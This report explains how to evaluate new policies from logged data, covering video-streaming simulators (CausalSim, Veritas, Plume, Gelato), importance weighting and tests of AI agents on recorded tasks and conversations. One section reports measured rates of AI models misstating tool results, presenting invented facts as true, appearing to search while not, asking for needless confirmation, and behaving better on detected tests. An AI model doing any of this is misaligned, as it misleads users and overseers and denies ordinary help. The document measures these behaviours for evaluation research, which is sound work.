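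In the worked example, u is the capacity, 6 Mbps, and F(a, u) is a/(0.5 + a/u), with a in megabits. A tester who knew F could calculate the capacity from the logged throughput of 1.5 Mbps for a 1 Mbit chunk, then use it to calculate the correct throughput of 4.4 Mbps for an 8 Mbit chunk. In practice, the tester knows neither F nor u, and one log entry fits many combinations of the two. A throughput of 1.5 Mbps could come from a fast path with a slow start or from a slow path.

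Each session got its algorithm at random, so u has the same distribution in every arm, apart from sampling error. Differences in throughput between the arms must therefore come from the algorithms' actions, and they narrow down the possibilities for F.

In the simplest case, F is a product, m = a × u, where the number a now represents how well each action uses the path. Suppose one arm always requests small chunks and averages 2 Mbps, and another always requests large chunks and averages 3 Mbps. The average u is the same in both arms, so a must be 3/2 = 1.5 times as large for large chunks. If a session in the small-chunk arm got 1.6 Mbps at some moment, a large chunk would have got 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 Mbps.

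Real algorithms choose large or small chunks according to conditions. Large chunks are mostly sent when conditions are better, so a tester can't compare the average throughput of all large chunks with that of all small ones. Only whole arms are comparable, so the tester has to solve a set of equations instead of calculating one ratio.

A single product is also too simple because the effect of chunk size depends on the path. In the worked example, moving from 1 Mbit to 8 Mbit chunks multiplies throughput by 2.9 on the 6 Mbps path but by only 1.8 on a 2 Mbps path. A sum of two products was enough to describe the artificial network almost perfectly.

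Alomar and colleagues prove that a tester can recover every missing throughput for a sum of r products under certain conditions. One is that the trial includes at least A × r sufficiently different policies, where A is the number of possible actions. With ten versions of each chunk, that would be at least ten policies, and Puffer's trial had five. The conditions are sufficient but not all necessary, so the method may still work with fewer. The team's practical version gives up the guarantee and uses three neural networks:

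1. The extractor takes the action and the throughput of a logged chunk and estimates u.
2. The discriminator receives only that estimate and tries to guess which algorithm was running.
3. The predictor takes the estimate, an action and the current buffer level, and calculates the next buffer level.

The training program adjusts the extractor and predictor to reduce

(prediction error)² − κ × (discriminator's error),

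where κ sets the balance between the two aims. If the extractor simply passed on the throughput, the discriminator could use it to tell the algorithms apart, and the total would be higher. The extractor therefore has to remove the effect of the algorithm's choices while keeping enough information for accurate predictions. With BBA's records left out, the trained discriminator gave almost the same probabilities whichever algorithm was running, and these were close to each algorithm's share of the data. It could do no better than guess.

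To simulate a new policy, the tester estimates u for each chunk in a logged session. The new policy then chooses based on the simulated buffer level, the predictor calculates the next level, and the process repeats. Even if the discriminator can only guess the arm, the estimates may still be wrong, because errors that are equally common in every arm would produce the same result. The tester therefore still needs to check the predictions against real outcomes.

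### Predictions for held-out arms and a live test

Alomar and colleagues left out BBA, BOLA1 and BOLA2 in turn, trained CausalSim and the ordinary neural network on data from the other four algorithms each time, and predicted how much the video had stalled for the missing algorithm's viewers.

| Method | Relative error in the stall ratio |
|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2–28% |
| Trace replay | 49–68% |
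| Ordinary neural network | 29–187% |

CausalSim also predicted the distribution of buffer levels better, with an average error 53% lower than replay's and 61% lower than the neural network's. The neural network did slightly better in about 30% of comparisons, but in these the old and new algorithms made similar choices and all three methods did well, as when BOLA1's traces were used to predict BOLA2. So plain replay may be good enough for a small change to an existing policy.

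Replay is useless for some problems. Another simulation sent jobs to eight servers with different speeds, so a job's time on a fast server couldn't stand in for its time on a slow one. CausalSim's median error in processing time was 24%, compared with 124% for the ordinary neural network. The true job sizes were known, and CausalSim's estimates of the hidden factor had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

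The live test concerned BOLA1, which had stalled 82% more than BBA in the original trial. The team suspected that its two settings were badly chosen. They used CausalSim to evaluate more than 150 variants of BOLA1 and BBA in two days, and picked a BOLA1 variant that it predicted would stall less than BBA with slightly better picture quality. Replay predicted that every variant of BOLA1 would stall more than BBA.

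Puffer ran the retuned algorithm from August to December 2022. It stalled 0.7 times as much as BBA, compared with the roughly 0.63 times that CausalSim had predicted. Replay had predicted 1.34 times, so an engineer who relied on it would have had no reason to try the algorithm.

The test covered only one variant, on slow streams, and the error margins on picture quality were too wide to rank the two algorithms. Puffer's viewers and networks had also changed since the original trial, so the team could check the comparison with BBA but not the predicted levels. The test is still good evidence for CausalSim over replay, because the two methods gave opposite predictions about which algorithm would stall less.

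### Repairing replay without a randomized trial

Another method, Veritas, needs no randomized data because Bothra and colleagues supply F themselves. It uses a simplified formula for how TCP speeds up, along with the state of the connection at the start of each download, to find capacity sequences that would explain the logged download times. By default, it samples five plausible sequences per session and replays the new policy on each, which gives the tester a range of predictions. In the emulated test with higher video qualities, Veritas correctly predicted almost no stalling.

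Veritas uses a known formula, so it can make predictions for chunk sizes that no one has tried. CausalSim can't learn the effect of an action that no arm took, and Bothra and colleagues doubt that it could predict the effect of adding 8K video. But Veritas's predictions can be only as accurate as its formula, and the researchers tested it in an emulator where they controlled the true capacity.

Some logs also contain too little information for either method. In the worked example, a 1 Mbit chunk takes 0.67 seconds, of which 0.5 is start-up. If the tester's estimate of the start-up time is wrong by 0.05 seconds, the estimated capacity could be anywhere from 4.6 to 8.6 Mbps. For an 8 Mbit chunk, the same error gives a range of 5.8 to 6.2 Mbps. Logs from a very cautious policy, which picks small chunks, are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much the path could have carried, and Veritas's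 predictions cover a wider range in those cases.

Randomization doesn't help either unless the method uses it. Sruthi and colleagues simulated a connection that alternated between 1 and 2 Mbps and a player that chose bitrates at random. Plain replay of those logs still gave download times that were off by about 20% in the worst sessions. Averaging the download times of chunks with the same bitrate gave larger errors. The best predictions came from also estimating where each download started in the connection's cycle.

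### Reweighting the log instead

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. Its standard form, importance weighting, doesn't predict the results of actions that the log lacks. It uses only sessions that really happened, and counts a session more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, give the formula:

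estimated score = average over sessions of w × R, where w = π(a₀|s₀)/π₀(a₀|s₀) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/π₀(a_T|s_T)

R is the session's score. π₀(a|s) is the probability that the old policy takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the same probability for the new policy. The weight w is the product of the ratios for every decision in the session.

The method needs no model of the network. The probability of a session depends on the policy's choices and on how the environment responds to them. Given the same actions, the responses are equally likely under both policies, so their probabilities cancel when the session's probability under one policy is divided by its probability under the other. Only the ratios of the policies' action probabilities remain. The tester does need to know the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new one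 might take.

Suppose a policy makes one decision per session. The old policy chooses the small version 80% of the time and the large one 20%, and the new policy does the reverse. In 100 logged sessions, 80 small choices score 1 each and 20 large choices score 2 each. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for small and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for large, so the estimate is (80 × 0.25 × 1 + 20 × 4 × 2)/100 = 1.8. This matches the new policy's expected score, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8.

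The weights multiply across a session's decisions. After ten decisions, a typical logged session has eight small choices and two large ones, and its weight is about 0.0002. A session with ten large choices has a weight of more than a million, but the old policy produces one only once in ten million sessions. The average is correct in the long run, but for most samples it depends on whether they include a few very rare sessions.

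Liu and colleagues work out the variance exactly for two policies with mirrored probabilities like these. If the old policy chooses one of the actions with probability ρ and there are n decisions, the variance of the weight is

Aⁿ − 1, where A = (ρ³ + (1 − ρ)³)/(ρ(1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.8, A is 3.25. The average weight should be 1, and the table shows how many sessions are needed to estimate it with a standard error of 0.1.

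| Decisions per session | Variance of the weight | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 225 |
| 5 | about 360 | about 36,000 |
| 10 | about 131,000 | about 13 million |

Using more similar policies only delays the problem. If the two policies choose an action with probabilities of 55% and 45%, the variance is about 0.5 after ten decisions but about 55 million after the roughly 450 decisions in a 15-minute Puffer stream.

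Researchers have tried to avoid this growth, which Liu and colleagues call the curse of horizon. One common refinement divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of sessions, which usually reduces the variance but adds some bias. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that, even with this refinement, the number of sessions needed can still grow as fast as 2 to the power of the number of decisions. Another refinement weights each reward using only the decisions up to that point. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) report in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this does not always reduce the variance.

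*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes comparing how often the two policies reach each state, rather than how likely they are to produce whole sessions. In the paper's version of the two-action example, the weights stay at 0.25 and 4 however long the session is. But the tester has to see the state to estimate how often the new policy would reach it, and in streaming the state includes the path's capacity, which is hidden.

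Puffer's logs are particularly unsuitable for importance weighting. Puffer chose an algorithm at random for each session, but BBA then always makes the same choice in the same situation. If a new policy disagrees with all the logged algorithms on even one chunk of a session, that session gets a weight of zero. Over hundreds of chunks, almost no sessions would have a nonzero weight.

Importance weighting works much better when each decision can be scored separately. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a test on a system that places advertisements beside search results. The researchers randomly varied the thresholds that control which advertisements get the most prominent positions, then reweighted the log to predict the effect of other thresholds. The predictions closely matched the results from a separate, equally large share of live traffic with thresholds about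 18% lower. The researchers assumed that users and advertisers wouldn't change their behaviour in response to the new thresholds.

Language models bring back the problem of long sequences, and often the tester can't calculate the weights at all. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that the probability of a response is often unavailable for models that outsiders can use but not inspect, so their method matches the old model's human-rated responses with the new model's unrated ones by meaning. For agents that take many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment and simulates the new agent in it. Both methods avoid the weights, but the tester has to trust a learned measure of meaning or a learned simulator.

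### What to check before using a log

A tester should first find out which decisions involved chance and whether the log gives their probabilities. Random assignment of whole sessions is enough for a method like CausalSim, while importance weighting needs randomness in the individual decisions. Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues note in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems* that cloud services already make random choices all the time, for example when they spread work across servers, and propose using records of these choices to evaluate new policies.

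A log without randomization is more useful if it includes all the inputs the old policy based its choices on. For a buffer-based algorithm, this means recording the buffer level, as *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) explains in a streaming example. If the log lacks both randomization and those inputs, the tester needs a trustworthy model of the environment, as with Veritas.

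The log must also contain enough examples of the actions the new policy would take. For a single decision, *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) shows that each outcome adds to the variance of the estimate in proportion to 1/p − 1, where p is the probability that the old policy took the action. This factor is 1 for an action the old policy took half the time, 99 for one it took 1% of the time, and infinite for one it never took. For replay, a useful measure is the average difference between the bitrates in the log and those the new policy chooses in simulation. Alomar and colleagues found that the errors of both replay and the neural network rose sharply as this difference grew.

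A log with good overall coverage can still have gaps. Bartulovic, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Biases in data-driven networking, and what to do about them*, warn that a log may have too little data on particular groups of users. A large service can also have too little data. To learn when shopping content is worth showing, Pinterest's engineers randomly showed or withheld it with equal probability on a small share of traffic. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) reports that the resulting dataset was orders of magnitude smaller than the company's usual logs.

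If the necessary actions are missing from the log, collecting more data is better than looking for a cleverer estimator. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) presents a way to choose which extra actions to log so that a limited amount of new data improves the estimate most.

Before making predictions, the tester can rerun the old policies on their own logged inputs and check whether they make the same choices. Alomar and colleagues did this with a day of Puffer's logs and got a perfect match for BOLA1 and BOLA2, and a 99.993% match for BBA. For the two versions of Fugu, 6% and 19% of choices didn't match, which Puffer's team traced to a software bug that affected the connection data. Alomar and colleagues therefore didn't use Fugu as a test case.

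The most convincing check is to remove all of one policy's data, build the simulator or estimator from the rest, and compare its predictions for that policy with what really happened. Repeating this for each policy also helps with choosing a simulator's settings. Alomar and colleagues trained 33 versions of CausalSim and measured each version's errors in predicting the algorithms in its training data from one another's traces. These errors correlated at 0.92 with the errors on an algorithm that the version had never seen.

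The held-out policy should differ from the others about as much as the new policy does, since almost any method would look good predicting BOLA2 from BOLA1. The errors should also be small compared with the difference that matters for the decision. In the original trial, BOLA2 stalled 12.8% less than BOLA1, but CausalSim's errors reached 28%, and it ranked the two policies in the wrong order.

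## Testing AI agents on recorded conversations and tasks

A log of conversations contains the customer's answer to the old agent's question, but not the answer to a different question a new agent might have asked. Logs of video downloads have the same gap. Testers of agents built on language models often avoid it by scoring one step at a time. They put the agent in a recorded situation and judge only what it does next.

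### Scoring each step against a recorded path

Many tests of agents that operate phones and websites start with a person demonstrating a task, such as booking a hotel in an app. The test's designers save a screenshot and the person's action at every step. At each step, the agent gets the instruction, one screenshot and a history of the earlier steps, and has to match the recorded action, like a driving model scored on a log. Whatever it chooses, it gets the next recorded screenshot.

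Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* that this method assumes the agent stays on the recorded path. If the agent taps the wrong button at the third step, the fourth step still shows the screen that the right button would have opened. Nothing in this kind of test responds to the agent's choices, whereas in trace replay at least the buffer does.

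An invented calculation shows how much this leaves out. Suppose an agent chooses correctly at 95% of steps and a task takes 20 steps. If no error can be undone, the agent completes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its tasks. If it notices and repairs some of its errors, then

task success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ,

where p is the accuracy per step, r is the share of errors it repairs and n is the number of steps. The formula treats errors as independent and ignores the time that repairs take.

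| Accuracy per step | Errors repaired | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 36% |
| 95% | half | 60% |
| 95% | 80% | 82% |
| 97% | none | 54% |
| 93% | 90% | 87% |

The agent with 93% accuracy completes far more tasks than the one with 97%, so a higher step score doesn't guarantee that an agent completes more tasks. A recorded path can't be used to measure r, because the agent never faces the consequences of its own mistakes.

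Another problem is that a phone task rarely has only one correct next action. Someone booking a flight might tap the search button, type a destination or open a shortcut. To build the test *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had language models propose actions for 508 recorded tasks, and 27 people corrected and extended the lists. They found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step. Scoring against a single path understated agents' performance by up to 16 percentage points.

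MobiBench accepts any valid action, and its scoring agreed with human evaluators 94.7% of the time. But it still takes the next screenshot from the default path and rewrites the history to match. For example, an agent that typed a destination is then given a history in which it tapped the search button instead. The agent also never sees a wrong screen that it has to recover from.

Alternative routes and repairs can together raise task completion far above what an agent's step score implies. UI-Venus-Navi-72B, a phone agent, matched the recorded action at 74% of steps in Qu and colleagues' tests. At that rate, with no alternatives and no repairs, it would complete about 7% of nine-step tasks. Yet it completed 66% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, which tests agents in running Android apps on tasks of roughly nine steps. The comparison is rough because the step score comes from different tasks,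 but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

### Putting the agent's own steps back into its history

In real use, an agent's history contains its own earlier actions and often its written reasoning, but a standard recorded test replaces these with the demonstrator's actions alone. The test in *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps everything the agent wrote in its history and ends the task at the first action that doesn't match the recording. One of its scores is progress, the average share of a task that the agent completes before that point.

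Lu and colleagues report that their version tracks AndroidWorld success closely, with an R² of 0.934, compared with 0.470 for a standard step score. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other explains. The close fit probably depends on which models are compared. The paper's main results list both progress and AndroidWorld success for 11 model versions, and the R² calculated over all 11 is about 0.6.

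Qu and colleagues let the task continue when the agent's action differs from the recording. The history contains the agent's own action and reasoning for each step where its action matches the recording, and the recorded action for every other step. Across six models, this raised the R² between test scores and AndroidWorld success from 0.48 to 0.62, though six models are too few to establish a difference of that size.

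| Model | Standard step score | With the agent's own history | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |

The standard score ranks the two models in the wrong order, while the repaired score ranks them correctly. But the models look about equal on both scores. Their repaired scores differ by less than two points, compared with 39 points when the models are tested in running apps.

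Lu and colleagues also found a sign of this problem when they trained copies of one model on the same demonstrations. Training with the demonstrator's history raised the model's success rate on AndroidWorld only from 14.9% to 15.7%, while training with the model's own history raised it to 30.4%. The second method also gave credit for later steps, so the history may not explain the whole difference.

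Both repairs are partial because the screens still come from the recording. They test whether an agent can continue from its own successful steps, but not whether it can recover when a step goes wrong.

### Letting a new model answer old conversations

Replaying a whole recorded conversation to test a new agent would fail quickly. Suppose a customer wants a refund, the old agent asks for the order number, and the customer replies "4417". If the new agent instead asks whether the parcel arrived damaged, "4417" makes no sense as an answer. Keeping the recorded replies would assume that the customer says the same thing whatever the agent asks, which is the exogenous trace assumption applied to conversation.

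OpenAI's researchers therefore cut each conversation at a user's message and discard everything after it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which refines categories of misbehaviour that three of them had published in December 2025. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each at a user's message.
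2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about having used a tool.
4. Use the rate of each kind as the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same checks to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files. These are some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2.

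| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

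The first two forecasts are impressive because both rates changed a great deal and the method predicted the new levels well. The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change would have been more accurate.

Across three releases, forecast and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of no change would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the method beat a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat that forecast in 8.

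The method is more useful for predicting the direction of a change. Its predictions were right in 12 of 13 cases among the disallowed-content categories that changed by at least that much in any of the releases. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, collected because they had made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of the 13.

Williams and colleagues finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which is a strength. However, they did this about six weeks after the release, having improved the method in the meantime, and they later corrected errors in the two forecasts they used for comparison.

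### The old model's influence and the missing user

The earlier turns of a replayed conversation were shaped by the old model, which may have asked different questions or made different mistakes than the new one would. To measure how much this matters, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment as well as GPT-5.2's. Switching between the two sources changed the rates much less than they had expected. If this had been the only source of error, the largest prediction error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

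Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service, which is encouraging because engineers can fix a setup. The team suspects the software that generated the replies and has since changed it. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and the result may not hold for a model with very different abilities.

A more basic problem is that replay omits the user's reaction to the new reply. If a reply encourages a lonely user to depend on the model, the user may send a more intense message, and the model may then give a worse reply. Replay includes only the first reply. The forecast rate of encouraging harmful dependence was 10.6 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1. The missing turns may partly explain the difference, although the test setup could also explain it.

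User reactions are also evidence of whether a reply was good. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that reasoning models can find previously unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. A replayed conversation lacks this evidence because it ends before a user can respond to the agent's new reply.

Agents that use tools raise a similar problem, because a reply may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had a language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and other records. A second model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulated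 sessions look realistic, but some of the tool responses may still have been wrong.

Real conversations have an advantage over invented tests because they are harder for models to recognize as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples in each conventional test. Replay therefore gives a model less opportunity to behave better because it has detected a test.

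OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before release. It acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get private conversations, so it also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they predicted which of two models would do better only 64% of the time.

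### Checking offline scores against live experiments

A company that runs many live experiments can check whether its offline scores predict the live results. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, using 27 experiments on a conversational assistant. The experiments provided 489 comparisons, each between a candidate version and its control.

The offline test used 4,832 recorded conversations, each cut off at a user's message. Both versions of the agent wrote the next reply, and a classifier trained on past conversations estimated how likely the user was to return within six hours. A formula then combined the difference in average scores with three other facts about the two versions, including whether the candidate's model was in a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The team fitted the formula to earlier experiments and then kept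 it fixed. The live test measured the change in user engagement over seven days.

The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight experiments run after the freeze. The formula did not have to predict a direction when its score was too uncertain.

| Comparisons | Method | Predictions | Right | Live result unclear | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier (78) | Formula | 42 | 25 | 17 | 0 |
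| Same tier (78) | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 17 | 0 |
| Different tiers (35) | Formula | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Different tiers (35) | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 0 | 31 |

The formula correctly predicted 58 of the 68 clear live effects and never predicted the wrong direction. An earlier batch of five experiments, also run after the freeze, gave a similar result.

The classifier alone failed badly when the versions came from different tiers. The formula corrected this using what past experiments had shown about tiers, which a tester can know without running any conversations. Its best results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can judge engagement from recorded replies. Comparisons within a tier are a better test of that, and there the formula had no established advantage over the classifier. Within-tier comparisons are also the most common kind in the tool's main uses,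 which are choosing between training checkpoints and choosing between system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model).

The study doesn't establish whether the predicted effect sizes were right. The formula predicts effects on a three-day scale, while the outcomes cover seven days. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96 in 286 earlier comparisons, but these include experiments used to develop the formula, and predictions can correlate strongly with actual effects even when the predicted sizes are wrong.

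The 113 comparisons are weaker evidence than 113 independent ones would be, because 100 of them came from four experiments and comparisons within an experiment can share a control group. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of clear effects predicted. F1 was 81% across all comparisons but 63% when each experiment counted equally. Every prediction came before its experiment, but the team chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after seeing the results.

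On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the best of five other offline evaluators the company used had an F1 of 47%, compared with 72% for a calibrated version of the team's score. A company that has never checked its offline scores against live results should probably not assume that those scores predict them.

The choice of recorded moments also matters. Li and colleagues had a language model pick turns where a stronger and a weaker assistant would probably respond differently. With 100 such cases, F1 was 66%, compared with 32% for 100 random ones. The advantage had mostly disappeared by 1,000 cases. This exploratory analysis suggests that small tests shouldn't be filled with greetings and simple requests.

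Even a perfect prediction of engagement would not show that an assistant helps people. Someone may return within six hours because the first answer was useful or because it was wrong.

### Questions that recorded data can and cannot settle

Recorded data is good evidence about single replies when the fault is visible in the reply itself, such as an invented fact or a false claim to have finished the work. It also works well for finding regressions, which are things a new version does worse than the old one. Both versions can answer the same messages, so the users cannot account for any difference in results.

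Rerunning the old policy on its own log is a useful check here too. If the policy's rates in replay differ from its rates in deployment, something in the test setup is probably wrong.

Recorded conversations are also useful for testing unusual requests, because a tester can replay one as often as necessary. Rare failures are harder to find, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Adding difficult cases makes failures easier to find, but the failure rate in that collection no longer estimates the rate in ordinary use unless the tester corrects for how the cases were chosen.

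For long interactions, the tester needs something that responds to the agent. A simulated user, which is a language model that plays the customer, can extend recorded conversations, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from extra turns in preliminary tests. In one set of Li and colleagues' comparisons, three extra turns raised F1 from 68% to 82%, but in a broader set the gain was about 7 points and could have been due to chance.

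Users also adapt to a new agent over weeks. When they find that it can handle larger jobs, they may give it those jobs, write shorter instructions and check its work less often. Conversations recorded before its release come from people who were used to the old agent, so even a very large log may contain few of the requests the new one will receive.

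## Building simulators and choosing what they contain

A simulator can respond to an agent's choices, but only in the ways its builders included, so good traces don't guarantee a good simulator.

### What good traces leave out

Traces may come from connections unlike those in deployment, as the FCC traces did for Puffer. Mao's team also left out traces that dropped to 0.2 Mbps or less, so Pensieve's original training contained no real outages.

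A trace also omits much of how a connection behaves, including what Yan and colleagues list as changing delays, competing traffic and the effect of chunk size on throughput. Filling these gaps with a model can introduce new errors. For example, CS2P, an algorithm that forecasts throughput, assumes a connection jumps between a few steady speeds. Yan and colleagues did not see this pattern in Puffer's data, and CS2P's gains had been smaller on real networks than in simulation.

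A small group of connections may also determine the result. In Puffer's 2019 trial, connections slower than 6 Mbps had about 30 times as many stalls per hour of viewing as faster ones. A simulator could reproduce the faster connections almost perfectly and still get the stall ratio badly wrong.

Taking traces from the live service solves the problem of which connections to include. But it adds no information about delay or competing traffic, and slow connections stay as rare as before.

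### Two follow-up tests on Puffer

Yan and colleagues ran two live tests that come close to controlled experiments on a simulator's contents. In one, which compared algorithms over 0.9 years of video, the emulator-trained Fugu did far worse than every other algorithm.

This shows that Fugu's design isn't enough by itself. The fixed 40-millisecond delay is a plausible cause of the problem in the emulator, though this result doesn't prove it. Fugu's predictor uses the connection's minimum round-trip time, which would hardly have varied in the emulator, so this copy had little chance to learn what a long or short time implies.

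In the other test, in January 2020, the team retrained Pensieve on traces drawn at random from Puffer sessions and changed nothing else. They compared it with the original Pensieve, BBA and Fugu over 3.8 years of video. The retrained version did better than the original, so the old traces were probably part of the problem. It was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu, which rules out unrepresentative throughput as the whole explanation.

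Several other explanations remain. The simulator still did not model changing delays or competing traffic, a random sample contained few slow connections, and Pensieve was still trained to maximize bitrate rather than SSIM. The original Puffer version had also been trained on 1,000 artificial videos, and the retrained one probably was too.

In his thesis, Yan suspected that model-free reinforcement learning, the kind Pensieve uses, was not yet feasible for choosing bitrates on the real internet. He thought simulators were too inaccurate to train in, and real connections were too noisy for an agent to detect the effect of a small change in its behaviour. The best evidence against this view came later, from an agent called Gelato.

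### Training on the rare slow connections

In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers had overlooked the mix of traces. In Puffer's data from April and May 2021, fewer than 6.5% of traces had a throughput below the average bitrate of the best version. An agent that trains on randomly chosen traces therefore spends most of its time on connections where it can simply request the best version, and gets little practice at the decisions that cause stalls.

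As a crude first remedy, the team split the traces into two groups at an average of 0.98 Mbps and trained an agent equally on both. In simulation, this beat random sampling both on slow traces and overall. A standard technique, which replays an agent's most surprising experiences more often, did not help, presumably because it can't supply experience of traces the agent has rarely encountered.

Their full method, Plume, automates the grouping:

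1. Plume describes each trace with 16 numbers, 7 for its typical throughput and 9 for its variation. It groups similar traces, measures how well each number predicts a trace's group, and drops the least useful. Repeating this removes about 40% of the numbers.
2. It groups the traces again using the remaining numbers. For Puffer, it tries between 6 and 15 clusters and keeps the number that separates the traces best.
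3. It gives each cluster a sampling weight of 1/f, where f is the cluster's share of all traces.

With K clusters, the chance of training on cluster i becomes

(1/fᵢ) × fᵢ ÷ K = 1/K,

so every cluster gets equal time. Suppose a log contains 9,000 fast traces, 800 uneven ones and 200 slow ones. Under random sampling, the agent trains on slow traces 2% of the time. With Plume's weights, it does so a third of the time, and each slow trace appears about 17 times as often.

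The argument for equal time assumes that an agent's room for improvement on a cluster is inversely proportional to how often it trains there. In this example, random sampling would leave 45 times as much room for improvement on slow traces as on fast ones. The assumption is only roughly true, because some connections are too slow even for the lowest-quality version of the video, and no amount of training will prevent stalls on them.

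A dynamic version of Plume adjusts the weights during training. A separate network learns to predict the agent's score on a trace from the trace's features, and Plume gives more weight to clusters where the predictions are poor or the scores are low. In artificial tests, an agent trained this way did about equally well on slow traces whether the training data was mostly fast, balanced or mostly slow, while the results of random sampling depended heavily on the mix. However, these artificial connections switched between two speeds, much like the steps that Yan's team did not see on Puffer.

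A tester who samples slow traces more often has to correct for the oversampling, as with a collection of difficult conversations. The tester can report results for each cluster separately, then weight them by the clusters' real shares.

### Gelato's live results

Gelato is the agent that Patel and colleagues trained with Plume. Like Pensieve, it is a neural network that learned by trial and error in a replay simulator. It optimizes for the same score as Fugu. It receives the size and SSIM of every version of the next five chunks, along with a record of stalls over the last 30 chunks, but not the TCP statistics that Fugu uses.

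The training program also compresses each chunk's score r before the agent learns from it:

compressed score = sign(r) × (√(|r| + 1) − 1) + 0.01r

Ignoring changes in quality, a 16 dB chunk with a one-second stall scores −84, which becomes about −9. With a ten-second stall it scores −984, which becomes about −40. The longer stall therefore counts about 4 times as much instead of 12 times, so a few disastrous downloads are less likely to dominate training.

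Puffer ran two versions of the same agent. Maguro was trained with Plume's fixed weights, and Unagi was trained on randomly chosen traces. From October 2022 to October 2023, Puffer streamed 58.9 years of video to more than 280,000 users across all its algorithms.

| Maguro compared with | Reduction in stalls | Gain in SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| BOLA1 as retuned with CausalSim | 75% | 0.28 dB |
| Fugu, February version | 78% | 0.12 dB |
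| BBA | 81% | 0.15 dB |

These are much larger gains than Fugu's in the 2019 trial, and they came from an agent trained entirely in simulation.

Maguro's picture quality was less steady than Fugu's, changing by an average of 0.77 dB between chunks compared with 0.53 dB. On the score that both agents try to maximize, the extra 0.24 dB of variation outweighs the 0.12 dB gain in quality. Maguro would still score higher overall if Fugu stalled more than about 0.08% of the time. Fugu stalled 0.13% of the time in 2019, so Maguro probably did score higher.

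The Fugu in this comparison was an old version that no longer learned from new data. But Maguro had also beaten the daily-retrained Fugu on stalls and quality from March to October 2022, when Puffer's algorithms streamed 25.5 years of video. Maguro's success is therefore not mainly due to Fugu being outdated.

### Why Gelato succeeded where retrained Pensieve did not

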